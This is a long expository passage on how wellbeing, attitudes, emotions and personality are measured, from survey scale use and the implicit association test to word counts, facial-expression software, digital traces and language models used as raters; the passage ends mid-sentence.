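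Correcting for differences in how people use response scales affects some findings much more than others. When Benjamin and colleagues studied how life satisfaction varied with age, income and similar characteristics, the correction barely changed the results. It changed several results for anxiety, because people's use of the scale differed more around the average anxiety answer. It mattered most for inequality, where removing both random response errors and differences in scale use reduced the variance in wellbeing between people by more than half.

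In one check, the correction strengthened the relationship between people's ratings of their own height on the 0 to 100 scale and their height in ordinary units. But people may use numbers differently when rating circles than when rating their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that general habits account for about three-fifths of the variation in scale use, and the rest is specific to the subject. Researchers can instead ask people to rate how satisfied imaginary characters are, but respondents may fill in missing details of a character's life from their own lives.

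The meaning of a scale can also change over time. Suppose people in a country rate their lives an average of 7 in 2000 and 7 again in 2010, but in 2010 they also rate their lives in 2000 as only a 6. They may have misremembered, or they may have become both more satisfied and stricter about what counts as a 7. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) uses such memories to correct American data, while allowing for errors of memory. Reported satisfaction in the United States had been flat for decades despite economic growth, a puzzle known as the Easterlin paradox. In the corrected data, satisfaction rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

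Their method also shows that Ukrainians' satisfaction fell after the Russian invasion, although the average answer was the same in 2023 as in 2018. This makes the correction more believable. Even so, Prati and Senik acknowledge that the flat American answers could be explained equally well by people really getting used to prosperity and no longer enjoying it.

### Whether stretching the scale changes who is happier

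Michell's doubt about whether satisfaction is a quantity leads to a more radical objection. Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that surveys can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, even if everybody uses the scale in the same way.

The American General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". To compare two towns, a researcher might assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each town and estimate the curve's mean and variance from the share of people who chose each answer. Suppose the estimated mean is 0.6 in Ashford and 0.5 in Brookside, with variances of 0.5 and 0.9. Ashford looks happier because its mean is higher.

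But if only the order is meaningful, the researcher could just as well replace each person's happiness, h, with e^h. This keeps everyone in the same order and in the same answer category, so it fits the survey equally well. It also stretches the top of the scale. The average is now

e^(μ + σ²/2)

which is about 2.3 for Ashford (e^0.85) and 2.6 for Brookside (e^0.95). Brookside now looks happier, because its greater spread puts more people at the very top. Bond and Lang prove that, under fairly general assumptions, some stretching of the scale can reverse any such ranking unless the two groups have exactly the same spread.

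Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of the findings held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. For example, under the usual bell-curve assumption, average happiness in the United States fell slightly as national income rose, but stretching the bottom of the scale made the relationship positive.

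*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes ranking groups by median happiness, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however anyone stretches the scale. But the median would not change if the most miserable tenth of a town became twice as miserable. Another proposal uses response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two options, so response times contain some information about how happiness is spread within each category.

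A third reply is that reversing a result usually requires an implausible stretching of the response scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked British and American respondents to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched how they had used a life-satisfaction scale. The average unevenness of the gaps was about 0.17, on a measure from 0, where all gaps are equal, to 1, where a single gap covers the whole scale. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

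Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Stretching the scale unevenly could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but only about 25% if the unevenness stayed within the range typical of respondents. Almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results could change direction within that range.

Stretching part of a happiness scale, so that the gaps between some scores count for more, can reverse some results but not others. If unemployed people are less likely than others to score above 1, above 2 and so on up to 9, their average will be lower however the scale is stretched. But suppose a training scheme reduces the number of very low scores and also the number of very high ones. The scheme will appear to raise average happiness if the bottom of the scale is stretched enough, and to lower it if the top is.

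Comparisons of the *size* of two effects are less reliable. An economist might use life-satisfaction data to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing a job. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even plausible stretching of the response scale could change such figures substantially. Governments that use these trade-offs to value their policies should therefore treat them with caution.

The evidence about spacing will not persuade everyone. If happiness has an order but no units, as Bond and Lang believe, respondents have no true spacing to report. Bond and Lang would still have to accept the roughly 40% of estimates that no stretching of the scale can reverse. Rankings of groups are harder to defend. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) concludes that researchers can use regressions on survey answers to learn something about what affects happiness,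 but not to rank groups by average happiness.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers also often want to use attitude surveys to predict conduct, but people may not act as their answers suggest. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. In *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), he reported that only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses they visited had refused to serve them. He later wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

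The study has weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The couple were also well dressed, friendly and accompanied by a white professor, and a manager who disliked the idea of Chinese guests in general might still have served them to avoid an awkward scene at the front desk. But later research also found a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Allan Wicker's *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) reviewed dozens of studies and found that the two seldom correlated above 0.30. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) found a somewhat higher average correlation of 0.38 across 88 studies.

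Attitude questions predict behaviour better when they closely match the behaviour. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about birth control and recorded whether they used the pill over the next two years. Pill use correlated at only 0.08 with women's general attitude to birth control, but at 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill during those two years. General attitudes are better at predicting general patterns of behaviour. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen (1974) found that attitudes to religion predicted single acts poorly but predicted a total across 100 religious behaviours much better. LaPiere's letters might therefore have been reasonable evidence of hostility towards Chinese people, even though they were a very poor proxy for how a business would treat one particular couple.

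### The implicit association test

People may also hide their attitudes or be unaware of them. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the *implicit association test* (IAT) in 1998 to measure attitudes without asking about them. In the best-known version, people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part, they press one key for white faces and pleasant words, and the other for black faces and unpleasant words. In another part, the pairings are swapped. Researchers take slower sorting in that part as a sign that a person associates white people more readily with pleasant things.

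The usual score is

D = (average time with black and pleasant paired − average time with white and pleasant paired) / standard deviation of all the times

If the two averages are 900 and 800 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, D is 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the advantage of people who are generally quick. The full procedure calculates D separately for a shorter and a longer set of trials and averages the two results. It also penalises mistakes, drops responses slower than ten seconds and excludes people who often respond too fast to have read the item.

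Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) are not very stable. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, report an average correlation of about 0.5 between two sittings. On the race IAT, a D score of 0.4 counts by convention as a "moderate" preference for white people, but with reliability that low, one sitting is poor evidence that a particular person has such a preference.

Estimates of how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts behaviour have fallen over time. A 2009 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.27 across topics that included consumer and political choices. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 between race IATs and measures of discrimination, and concluded that the tests did no better than simple questionnaires. Benedek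 Kurdi and colleagues (2019) combined 217 research reports on behaviour towards social groups and found that the IAT and self-report each made a small separate contribution to predicting behaviour, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11. If the IAT avoided the faults of self-report, one would expect it to have a larger advantage over self-report.

A further test is whether behaviour changes when the score does. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) combined 492 studies of the IAT and similar tests. Researchers could change the scores, usually only slightly, but these changes did not explain any changes in behaviour. Lower IAT scores after staff training therefore do not show that the staff will treat anybody better.

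The test's defenders reply that measurement error hides part of the relationship. If the IAT and the measure of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of 0.20. They also argue that study design matters. In Kurdi and colleagues' review, the average correlation was 0.37 in a small group of studies whose methods were well suited to finding a relationship, and 0.02 in those whose methods were least suited. Finally, they note that most of the experiments that changed people's scores used a single brief session, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a deep or lasting change.

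Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek (2015) also argue that a weak tendency can do great harm when it affects millions of decisions or the same person repeatedly. This is true of any small bias, but the argument assumes that the associations affect the decisions, which a correlation alone does not show. The defenders have a stronger case for using the test to study groups. Random errors largely cancel out in a city's average, so differences between cities can be reliable even if individual scores are unstable. Greenwald and colleagues advise against using the test to diagnose individuals.

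### Why survey answers remain the yardstick

Survey answers are often the best evidence available, despite their faults. Nobody is better placed than the respondent to report how they judge their own life. The OECD advises statistics offices not to accept an answer from another member of the household on a respondent's behalf. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD member countries asked about life satisfaction in national surveys.

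The answers also predict outcomes that do not depend on how people fill in questionnaires. The OECD cites research that links people's reported wellbeing to their later health, employment and voting. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence that people who report lower satisfaction with their job or housing are more likely to leave it later, and that the relationship is roughly linear. Answers that were mostly noise or politeness would be unlikely to predict resignations.

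People who develop other proxies for wellbeing, including programs that estimate it from language, usually check them against survey answers. Because random error in the answers weakens correlations (attenuation), even a perfect measure of satisfaction would correlate at only about 0.84 (√0.7) with answers that have a reliability of 0.7.

Systematic errors in survey answers can make a program trained on them seem better at estimating life satisfaction than it is. Some people tend to answer 10 whatever their lives are like, and the program could match the answers more closely by learning to identify these people. Developers can partly guard against this by also comparing the program's output with calibration questions, friends' impressions or later behaviour.

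The best indicator depends on the quality being measured. A person's own answer is better evidence of their life satisfaction than their spending or their smile. But someone who wants to know whether a hotel turns away Chinese guests would learn more from sending a Chinese couple to the front desk than from writing to the manager.

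## Words, faces and digital traces as indicators

Sending people to hotel front desks, as LaPiere did, is slow and expensive. Social media posts, videos and phone logs already record much of what millions of people say and do, so researchers and companies look there for signs of feeling or character. They usually check those signs against a questionnaire or the judgement of someone who has watched or listened to the person.

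### Scoring happiness by counting words

A word list gives each word a fixed score, and a program averages the scores of the words in a text. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, built one of the most popular lists. They collected 10,222 common words from Twitter, books, song lyrics and the New York Times, then paid online workers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). A word's score is the average of 50 ratings. For a whole text,

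happiness = sum of (word's score × times it appears) / number of scored words

Analysts usually ignore words that score between 4 and 6, because "the" and "of" would otherwise swamp the rest.

In *Happiness and the Patterns of Life* (2013), "happy" scores 8.30, "pancake" 6.96 and "crash" 2.60. Suppose one morning's posts from a small town contain "happy" three times, "pancake" once, "crash" twice and otherwise only neutral words. The town's happiness is

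(3 × 8.30 + 6.96 + 2 × 2.60) / 6 ≈ 6.18

If two more people write "happy" sarcastically, the score rises to 6.71.

Another popular program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), mostly counts words by category. If 4 of the 100 words in a post are on its list of positive emotion words, the post scores 4% for positive emotion.

### Emotion words and felt emotion

Word counts are a poor guide to how a particular person feels. In the four studies in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019), young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. These reports did not predict the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts, or vice versa. Simulations with many more observations produced significant relationships, but in three of the six models these had the opposite sign from the one expected. Human judges' ratings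 of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts did not capture.

Speech gives a similar result. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment by Jessie Sun and colleagues in which 185 American students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for a week. The number of emotion words they spoke was unrelated to the moods they reported four times a day. Research assistants who listened to the recordings could judge the students' moods to some extent, perhaps from their tone of voice. LIWC also makes mistakes that a listener would not, such as counting "pretty" as a positive word in "pretty terrible".

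Some studies find a weak relationship between the emotional words people use and how they feel. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. In *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, patients with depression used somewhat more positive words when they felt better.

Word lists seem to work best when people are trying to describe an experience. *The words of our inner worlds* found that the emotion words in people's accounts of dreams and wandering thoughts matched their ratings of those episodes. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, tested five dictionaries on several kinds of text. When people told a camera about a good or bad event, the scores for positive and negative language correlated with the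 speakers' own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. In half-hour video calls between strangers, no dictionary showed a consistent relationship with how the speakers said they had felt, perhaps partly because people in conversation also use emotion words to joke, sympathise and be polite. Munin and colleagues point out that the self-reports may be at fault too, because it is hard to rate half an hour of feeling with one number.

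### Comparing places and comparing days

These errors can persist even across millions of posts. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 American counties. Counties whose tweets used happier words tended to have less satisfied residents. LIWC's positive emotion score correlated with a county's average life satisfaction at −0.21, and the score from Dodds and colleagues' word list at −0.27.

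Much of the error came from a few common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower wellbeing. "Lol" can express irony, flirtation or sympathy as well as amusement. Some negative words, such as "frustrating" and "dangerous", were more common in counties with higher wellbeing, probably because older and better-educated people used them more. This is differential error, so collecting more tweets would not remove it.

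Jaidka and colleagues improved the results by deleting the most misleading words. Removing three words from LIWC changed its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, and removing 15 from Dodds and colleagues' list changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they used the same survey to identify the misleading words and to measure the improvement.

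Models that learned from the survey which words went with wellbeing were more successful. Those trained directly on county averages reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Such models can treat "taxes" and "mortgages" as signs of higher wellbeing, because people who write about them tend to be better off. That helps to map wellbeing, but it also means the models partly detect prosperity. Across counties, life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with an index of income and education, and controlling for both greatly weakened most of the relationships between language and wellbeing. An economist who used the models' estimates to study whether money makes counties happier would risk circular reasoning.

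*The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing* (Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues, 2024) combined many studies and found that wellbeing estimates based on social media language had an average correlation with surveys of 0.33 for individuals and 0.54 for regions.

Word lists can work much better for tracking one community over time. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) compared 20 days of posts on an Austrian newspaper's forum with 268,128 mood reports from its readers. LIWC's daily score for the forum correlated at 0.74 with the share of readers in a good mood, and its score for Austrian tweets correlated at 0.66. Averaging LIWC's score with a trained classifier's raised the forum correlation to 0.93.

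Habits of speech may explain why days are easier to compare than counties. The use of "lol" varies a lot between Alabama and Vermont, but probably not much from one day to the next in the same place. A habit that adds the same amount to every day's score does not affect the correlation. The test covered only twenty days, though, and the forum result had a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.89. LIWC's negative words also showed almost no correlation on the forum (r = 0.03), perhaps because Austrians use dialect to express negative feelings.

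Some researchers limit their claims to what people express. In *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, Xu (2026) analysed 364,118 posts from around the time of Earth Day and three other climate campaigns. The share of posts with happy wording was about 9 percentage points higher during the campaigns, though this estimate was uncertain, and language about taking action became less common. Xu calls the first result a rise in "expressed happiness" and states that the users' own happiness remains unobserved.

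Xu's score correlated at 0.41 with Dodds and colleagues' list and at 0.55 with LIWC. Xu does not treat this as independent evidence of validity, because all three methods analyze the same words. The same caution applies to *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination*, which checked a word list against two AI models' classifications of the same posts. Such agreement can show that a program classifies a post correctly, but not that the writer felt what the post expresses. Language models that process whole sentences should rarely misclassify "pretty terrible", but they have the same limit.

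### What a face reveals

Software that infers emotions from faces usually relies on what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that each emotion has its own recognisable expression. On this view, an angry person furrows their brows, widens their eyes and tightens their lips. The software detects these movements in an image and converts them into a score for anger.

Detecting facial movements is easier than inferring emotions from them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best programs of the time agreed with trained human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front, but that accuracy fell below 83% on everyday photographs. Those figures are old, but even a program that detected every movement would still need a rule for inferring an emotion from a scowl. *The emotion–facial expression link*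 (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) notes that the developers of several such tools took the link between expression and emotion for granted.

To test the link between emotion and facial expression, researchers show people something that should provoke an emotion, ask how they feel and record their faces. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the strength of an expression correlated at 0.32 on average with the measure of emotion. The full predicted expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry.

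People also make the expressions without feeling the emotions. Most studies don't report how often this happens, but research on smiles gives some idea. Many psychologists have regarded the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, smiled this way after winning a match. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

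Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that expressions vary too much between people, situations and cultures for anyone to infer an emotion from the face alone. For example, Americans associate a wide-eyed gasp with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat.

Supporters of the common view reply that people often hide or exaggerate their emotions, which can make a true link between face and feeling look weak. They also dispute how weak the link is. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 for full expressions and concluded that there was no meaningful link. *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023) argues from the same analyses that the link is as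 much as 1.5 times the size of an average effect in social psychology. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports. But the study did not record what the people in the videos felt.

Both sides can be partly right, because the link between scowling and anger could be strong enough to support a theory of emotion but far too weak to use in a disciplinary hearing. Suppose a camera observes an employee 1,000 times. The employee is angry on 100 of these occasions and scowls on 25 of them. On the other 900 occasions, the employee scowls 45 times, perhaps from concentration. A scowl is five times as likely when the employee is angry, and the correlation between scowling and anger is about 0.24, which is respectable for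 social psychology. Yet only 25 of the 70 scowls (36%) come from anger, and a program that looked for scowls would miss 75 of the 100 angry occasions.

Newer evidence gives little reason to trust the software more. Munin and colleagues studied video calls and found that automated readings of the speakers' faces tended not to match the feelings the speakers reported. The software did rate people who used more positive language as happier, but the link was weak. Part of the problem may be that the program had not been adapted to faces in conversation, which move differently from posed ones.

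### The European ban

The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* says that organisations had used or tested emotion-reading software for purposes including hiring and surveillance. After the report came out, the recruitment company HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion-reading feature of its face software.

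The European Union went further in its AI Act, which prohibits the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The reasons in the Act's preamble closely resemble Barrett and colleagues' criticisms, including that the same emotion can look different in different people and situations.

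The ban applies to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers job applicants as well as employees, but not programs that infer emotion only from the content of written messages. An employer may not use a webcam to detect anger in its staff, but this ban does not stop it from counting angry words in their emails, even though word counts are also poor evidence of what one person feels. Most other emotion-recognition systems remain legal in the EU, although the Act classes them as high-risk.

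### Personality from likes

Personality might be easier to infer from records than emotion, because it changes slowly and affects many small choices. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) tested this with the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also filled in a personality questionnaire. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing they could like, such as a band or a brand. They compressed the columns into 100 dimensions summarising which likes tended to go together, then fitted a regression to some people's questionnaire scores and used it to predict other people's.

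The predictions correlated with the questionnaire at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three main traits. The result for openness was impressive because two sittings of the questionnaire itself correlated at only 0.55. The correlation for life satisfaction was 0.17. If you picked two of these people at random, you could use their likes to identify the more extraverted one about 63% of the time, but the more satisfied one only about 55%.

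Later work mostly confirmed these figures. A meta-analysis by Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni (2018) found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion across several kinds of digital footprint. Facebook tightened outside access to users' data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of people. Researchers have since turned to language models that estimate personality from text.

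The apparent accuracy of a personality estimate also depends on what researchers compare it with. *The kernel of truth in text based personality assessment* combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and examined 52 categories of words. Together, the categories explained 5.1% of the variance in people's descriptions of their own personality, but 38.5% in observers' descriptions of them. The higher figure may reflect things that observers notice and people don't admit about themselves. But if the observers had only the text, it mainly shows that word counts can reproduce a reader's impression, including any stereotypes behind it.

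Most of these programs also depend on the questionnaires they are supposed to replace. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026) calls this the "invasive proxy paradox". For example, an employer might monitor thousands of messages to avoid relying on what staff say about their engagement, but use a program that was trained on people's answers to engagement surveys.

### Logged and reported screen time

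A log can be much better than a questionnaire for finding out what people did, as opposed to what they are like. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's own estimates of their use of phones and other digital media with automatic records, and found a correlation of 0.38. For questionnaires on "problematic" use, which cover experiences such as losing control, the correlation with logged use was only 0.25. Sindhu Ernala and colleagues (2020) compared estimates from nearly 50,000 Facebook users with the company's records and found that people tended to overestimate how long they spent on the site but underestimate how often they visited.

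Errors in self-reported phone use matter in research on technology and mental health. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, a survey can show a false link between phone use and unhappiness. Phone logs avoid this error because they don't rely on people's estimates.

Logs also contain errors. A phone's record leaves out time on a laptop and includes time when a child borrows the phone or a video plays to an empty room. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* cites a comparison of surveys with smartphone records that found very low correlations for several behaviours and concluded that neither source was a perfect standard. The low correlation for problematic use may reflect a real difference between hours of use and loss of control, rather than a fault in the questionnaire. Someone can spend five hours a day on a phone for work without any loss of control, while someone else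 feels unable to stop after one hour. Even an accurate record of hours does not show whether the time did the user any good.

### How the platform shapes the record

A digital trace is a record of a person's behaviour in a system built for another purpose. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* gives the example of an employee who takes a long time to answer a message. The delay could come from low motivation, but also from a heavy workload, deep concentration, illness, a different time zone or a faulty notification. The email server records the same delay in each case, and it has no record of a conversation in the corridor that made an email unnecessary.

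A platform affects what people do as well as which data it records. People can only like what they see, and the site's software largely decides what they see. If Facebook showed students more pages about science, they might like more of them, and a program that estimates curiosity from likes might rate them as more curious even if they had not changed. In June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) made users' likes private. A researcher who saw more likes for controversial posts that summer could not tell from the likes alone whether opinions had changed or people had just become less cautious.

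Some platform effects are easy to miss in a finished dataset. Dodds and colleagues collected tweets at an uneven rate because Twitter kept changing its data feed. They also gave the New York Times' tweets the same weight as anyone else's, and their data included posts from automated accounts. A retweet copies the original text, so it gets the same happiness score regardless of how the person who shared it felt. Xu therefore does not treat matching scores between posts and retweets as evidence that happiness spreads from person to person.

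Researchers can reduce some of these problems by averaging each person's tweets before combining them across people, instead of pooling random tweets. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes this shift, which keeps someone who posts 500 times a day from counting as much as 500 people. But averaging does not help if a platform brings out a quality differently in different groups. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, lists this among the possible sources of bias. For example, if women post fewer opinions because they expect more harassment, a program may underestimate how assertive they are.

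### Personality scores sold to employers

Several companies sell software that estimates job applicants' personality from their CVs, online profiles or video interviews. Alene Rhea and colleagues (2022) audited two of these products, Humantic AI and Crystal, by changing details that should not affect the scores. Crystal often scored the same CV differently as a PDF than as plain text. Humantic AI gave different scores for a person's CV and LinkedIn profile, and adding a link to the profile in the CV could change the CV's score. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test.

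Indicators drawn from video can be just as fragile. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the company Retorio that scores personality from video. They found that glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background could change a person's scores.

Both investigations tested particular products at a single point in time, and the companies may have improved them since. But even a stable score could be invalid, for example if it depended on the applicant's surname.

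An employer may only want to predict who will do the job well, not to measure personality. Suppose a program's score correlates with conscientiousness at 0.3, as the predictions from Facebook likes did, and conscientiousness correlates with job performance at about 0.2, a typical result in hiring research. If the score has no other connection with performance, the two will correlate at only 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). An employer who used the score to choose between two random applicants would then pick the better worker about 52% of the time. The real correlation could be higher or lower. To measure it, the employer would have to score a group of applicants, hire them without looking at the scores, and later compare the scores with their job performance.

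## Language models as raters of people and as simulated respondents

Employers no longer need specialised software to score an applicant's personality. They can use a general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, as a rater by pasting in the applicant's CV and asking how conscientious the applicant seems. Researchers can also use a model as a substitute respondent by describing a person and asking it to answer a questionnaire as that person would.

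Either way, the model's output is usually a proxy for a proxy. Researchers check a model's estimate of someone's life satisfaction against the person's own answer, which is only an indicator of that satisfaction. Suppose the estimates correlate with the answers at 0.5, and the answers correlate with satisfaction at 0.84. These two correlations do not determine how well the estimates track satisfaction, and that correlation may be anything from about −0.05 to 0.89.

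### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to estimate the life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, of 64,000 World Values Survey participants, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models were given a profile of each person that listed facts such as country, age, income group, health and employment, along with some attitudes, including how much freedom the person felt they had. None of the models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) was among the strongest in 2025, and all are far behind the best models of late 2026.

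GPT's and LLaMA's estimates differed from people's own answers by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma's by 1.80. An ordinary regression on the same information was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the respondents before testing it on the rest, but did not fit the language models to any of them. Still, a regression is probably the better choice for anyone who already has survey data. The language models would be most useful in countries without good surveys, but their errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

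The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for income, health and other personal characteristics, countries still ranged from 2.1 points below the United States in satisfaction to 1.0 above it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were less satisfied. In the models' estimates, most countries fell within half a point of the United States, and in LLaMA's, most fell within 0.2, even though every profile named the country.

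The models erred partly because they applied much the same rules everywhere. Extra income goes with a larger gain in satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same gain in rich and poor ones. They also gave too little weight to perceived freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education. All four were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, so a charity using them to find unhappy people would get its worst estimates for the people it most wanted to help.

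Pataranutaporn and colleagues then tried telling Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell towards the survey figures but remained too high. Its estimates for Latin America also changed, although the added sentence did not mention that region. Anyone who corrects a model this way therefore has to recheck the estimates that were already about right.

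### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

The same researchers suspected that the models relied on how similar two phrases sound rather than on what is known about satisfaction. They tested this with invented facts that no survey could contain. In one version, they gave a model fake research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then added one of seven statements to each profile. Two came from the fake papers, and the other five formed a gradual path between them, from hearing messages from mythical beings to keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

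The predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA fell gradually along the path, whereas a model that applied the fake papers only to the two activities they covered would have treated the five new statements as irrelevant. When the researchers swapped the claims in the fake papers, the predictions rose along the path instead. Fake papers on unrelated subjects had no such effect. Claude's predictions showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

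The experiment shows that these models extend a finding to similar wording. It is weaker evidence that they lack understanding, because a thoughtful person who believed the papers might also guess that messages from mythical beings are good for you. Extending findings this way becomes harmful when similar phrases correspond to different patterns in the data. For example, people often talk about education and success together, but education has only a modest relationship with life satisfaction once income, health and employment are taken into account.

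### Scoring what people say and write

A person's own words could, in principle, reveal more than a profile that contains only what a survey asked. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, used 12 models to rate the wellbeing of 111 people in Scotland from accurate transcripts of them speaking for a minute or two about a typical day in lockdown. The models scored each person on qualities such as autonomy, purpose in life and relationships with others. Llama 3.3 70B had the best result on the full sample, a correlation of 0.44 with a standard questionnaire.

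The paper's abstract reports a much higher correlation, 0.8 on 80% of the data. Loweimi and colleagues got this by sorting the recordings by how far the model's score was from the questionnaire score and excluding the 20% with the largest gaps. Nobody could do this for a new speaker without already knowing their questionnaire score. Excluding the largest gaps also raises any correlation. If you take two columns of unrelated random numbers on the same scale and delete the 20% of rows where the two numbers differ most, the remaining rows will correlate at about 0.39.

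The paper also reports that a DeepSeek model had the highest rank correlation, 0.50, though it was not significant. The mean, median, range and spread reported for the model's scores are exactly those of three people who scored 53, 90 and 103, so it seems to have produced usable scores for only three of the 111 people.

Results are far better when people set out to describe the quality being measured. Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, used answers from 145 people to questions such as whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks. They scored the answers with *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They drew a line through this space from words such as "sad" to words such as "happy", and a person's score was the position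 of their answer along it:

score = (embedding of the answer · direction of the line) / length of the direction

When people picked words from a list, the scores correlated with a depression questionnaire at up to 0.87, after a correction for errors in the questionnaire. The correlation for the same line fell to 0.13 when people wrote a paragraph instead. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores raised it to 0.50, and a line based on questionnaire items reached 0.79.

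The method has the advantage of needing no training on questionnaire scores. But choosing "hopeless" from a list in answer to a question about depression is much like filling in a questionnaire. A simple program that scores the sentiment of words did about as well as the embeddings on the short answers. This suggests that the result came mostly from asking people directly about depression, so 0.87 is weak evidence of how well anyone could detect depression from ordinary emails.

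### Distance between texts as a measure

Other researchers use the distance between two embeddings as a measure in itself. For example, they may call a scientific paper novel if its embedding is far from those of earlier papers. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that this renames a geometric property as a social one without showing that the two match.

An embedding reflects everything about a text, including its topic, style and length. Suppose, generously, that it kept a paper's ideas and its topic on separate axes. The squared distance between two papers would still add up both:

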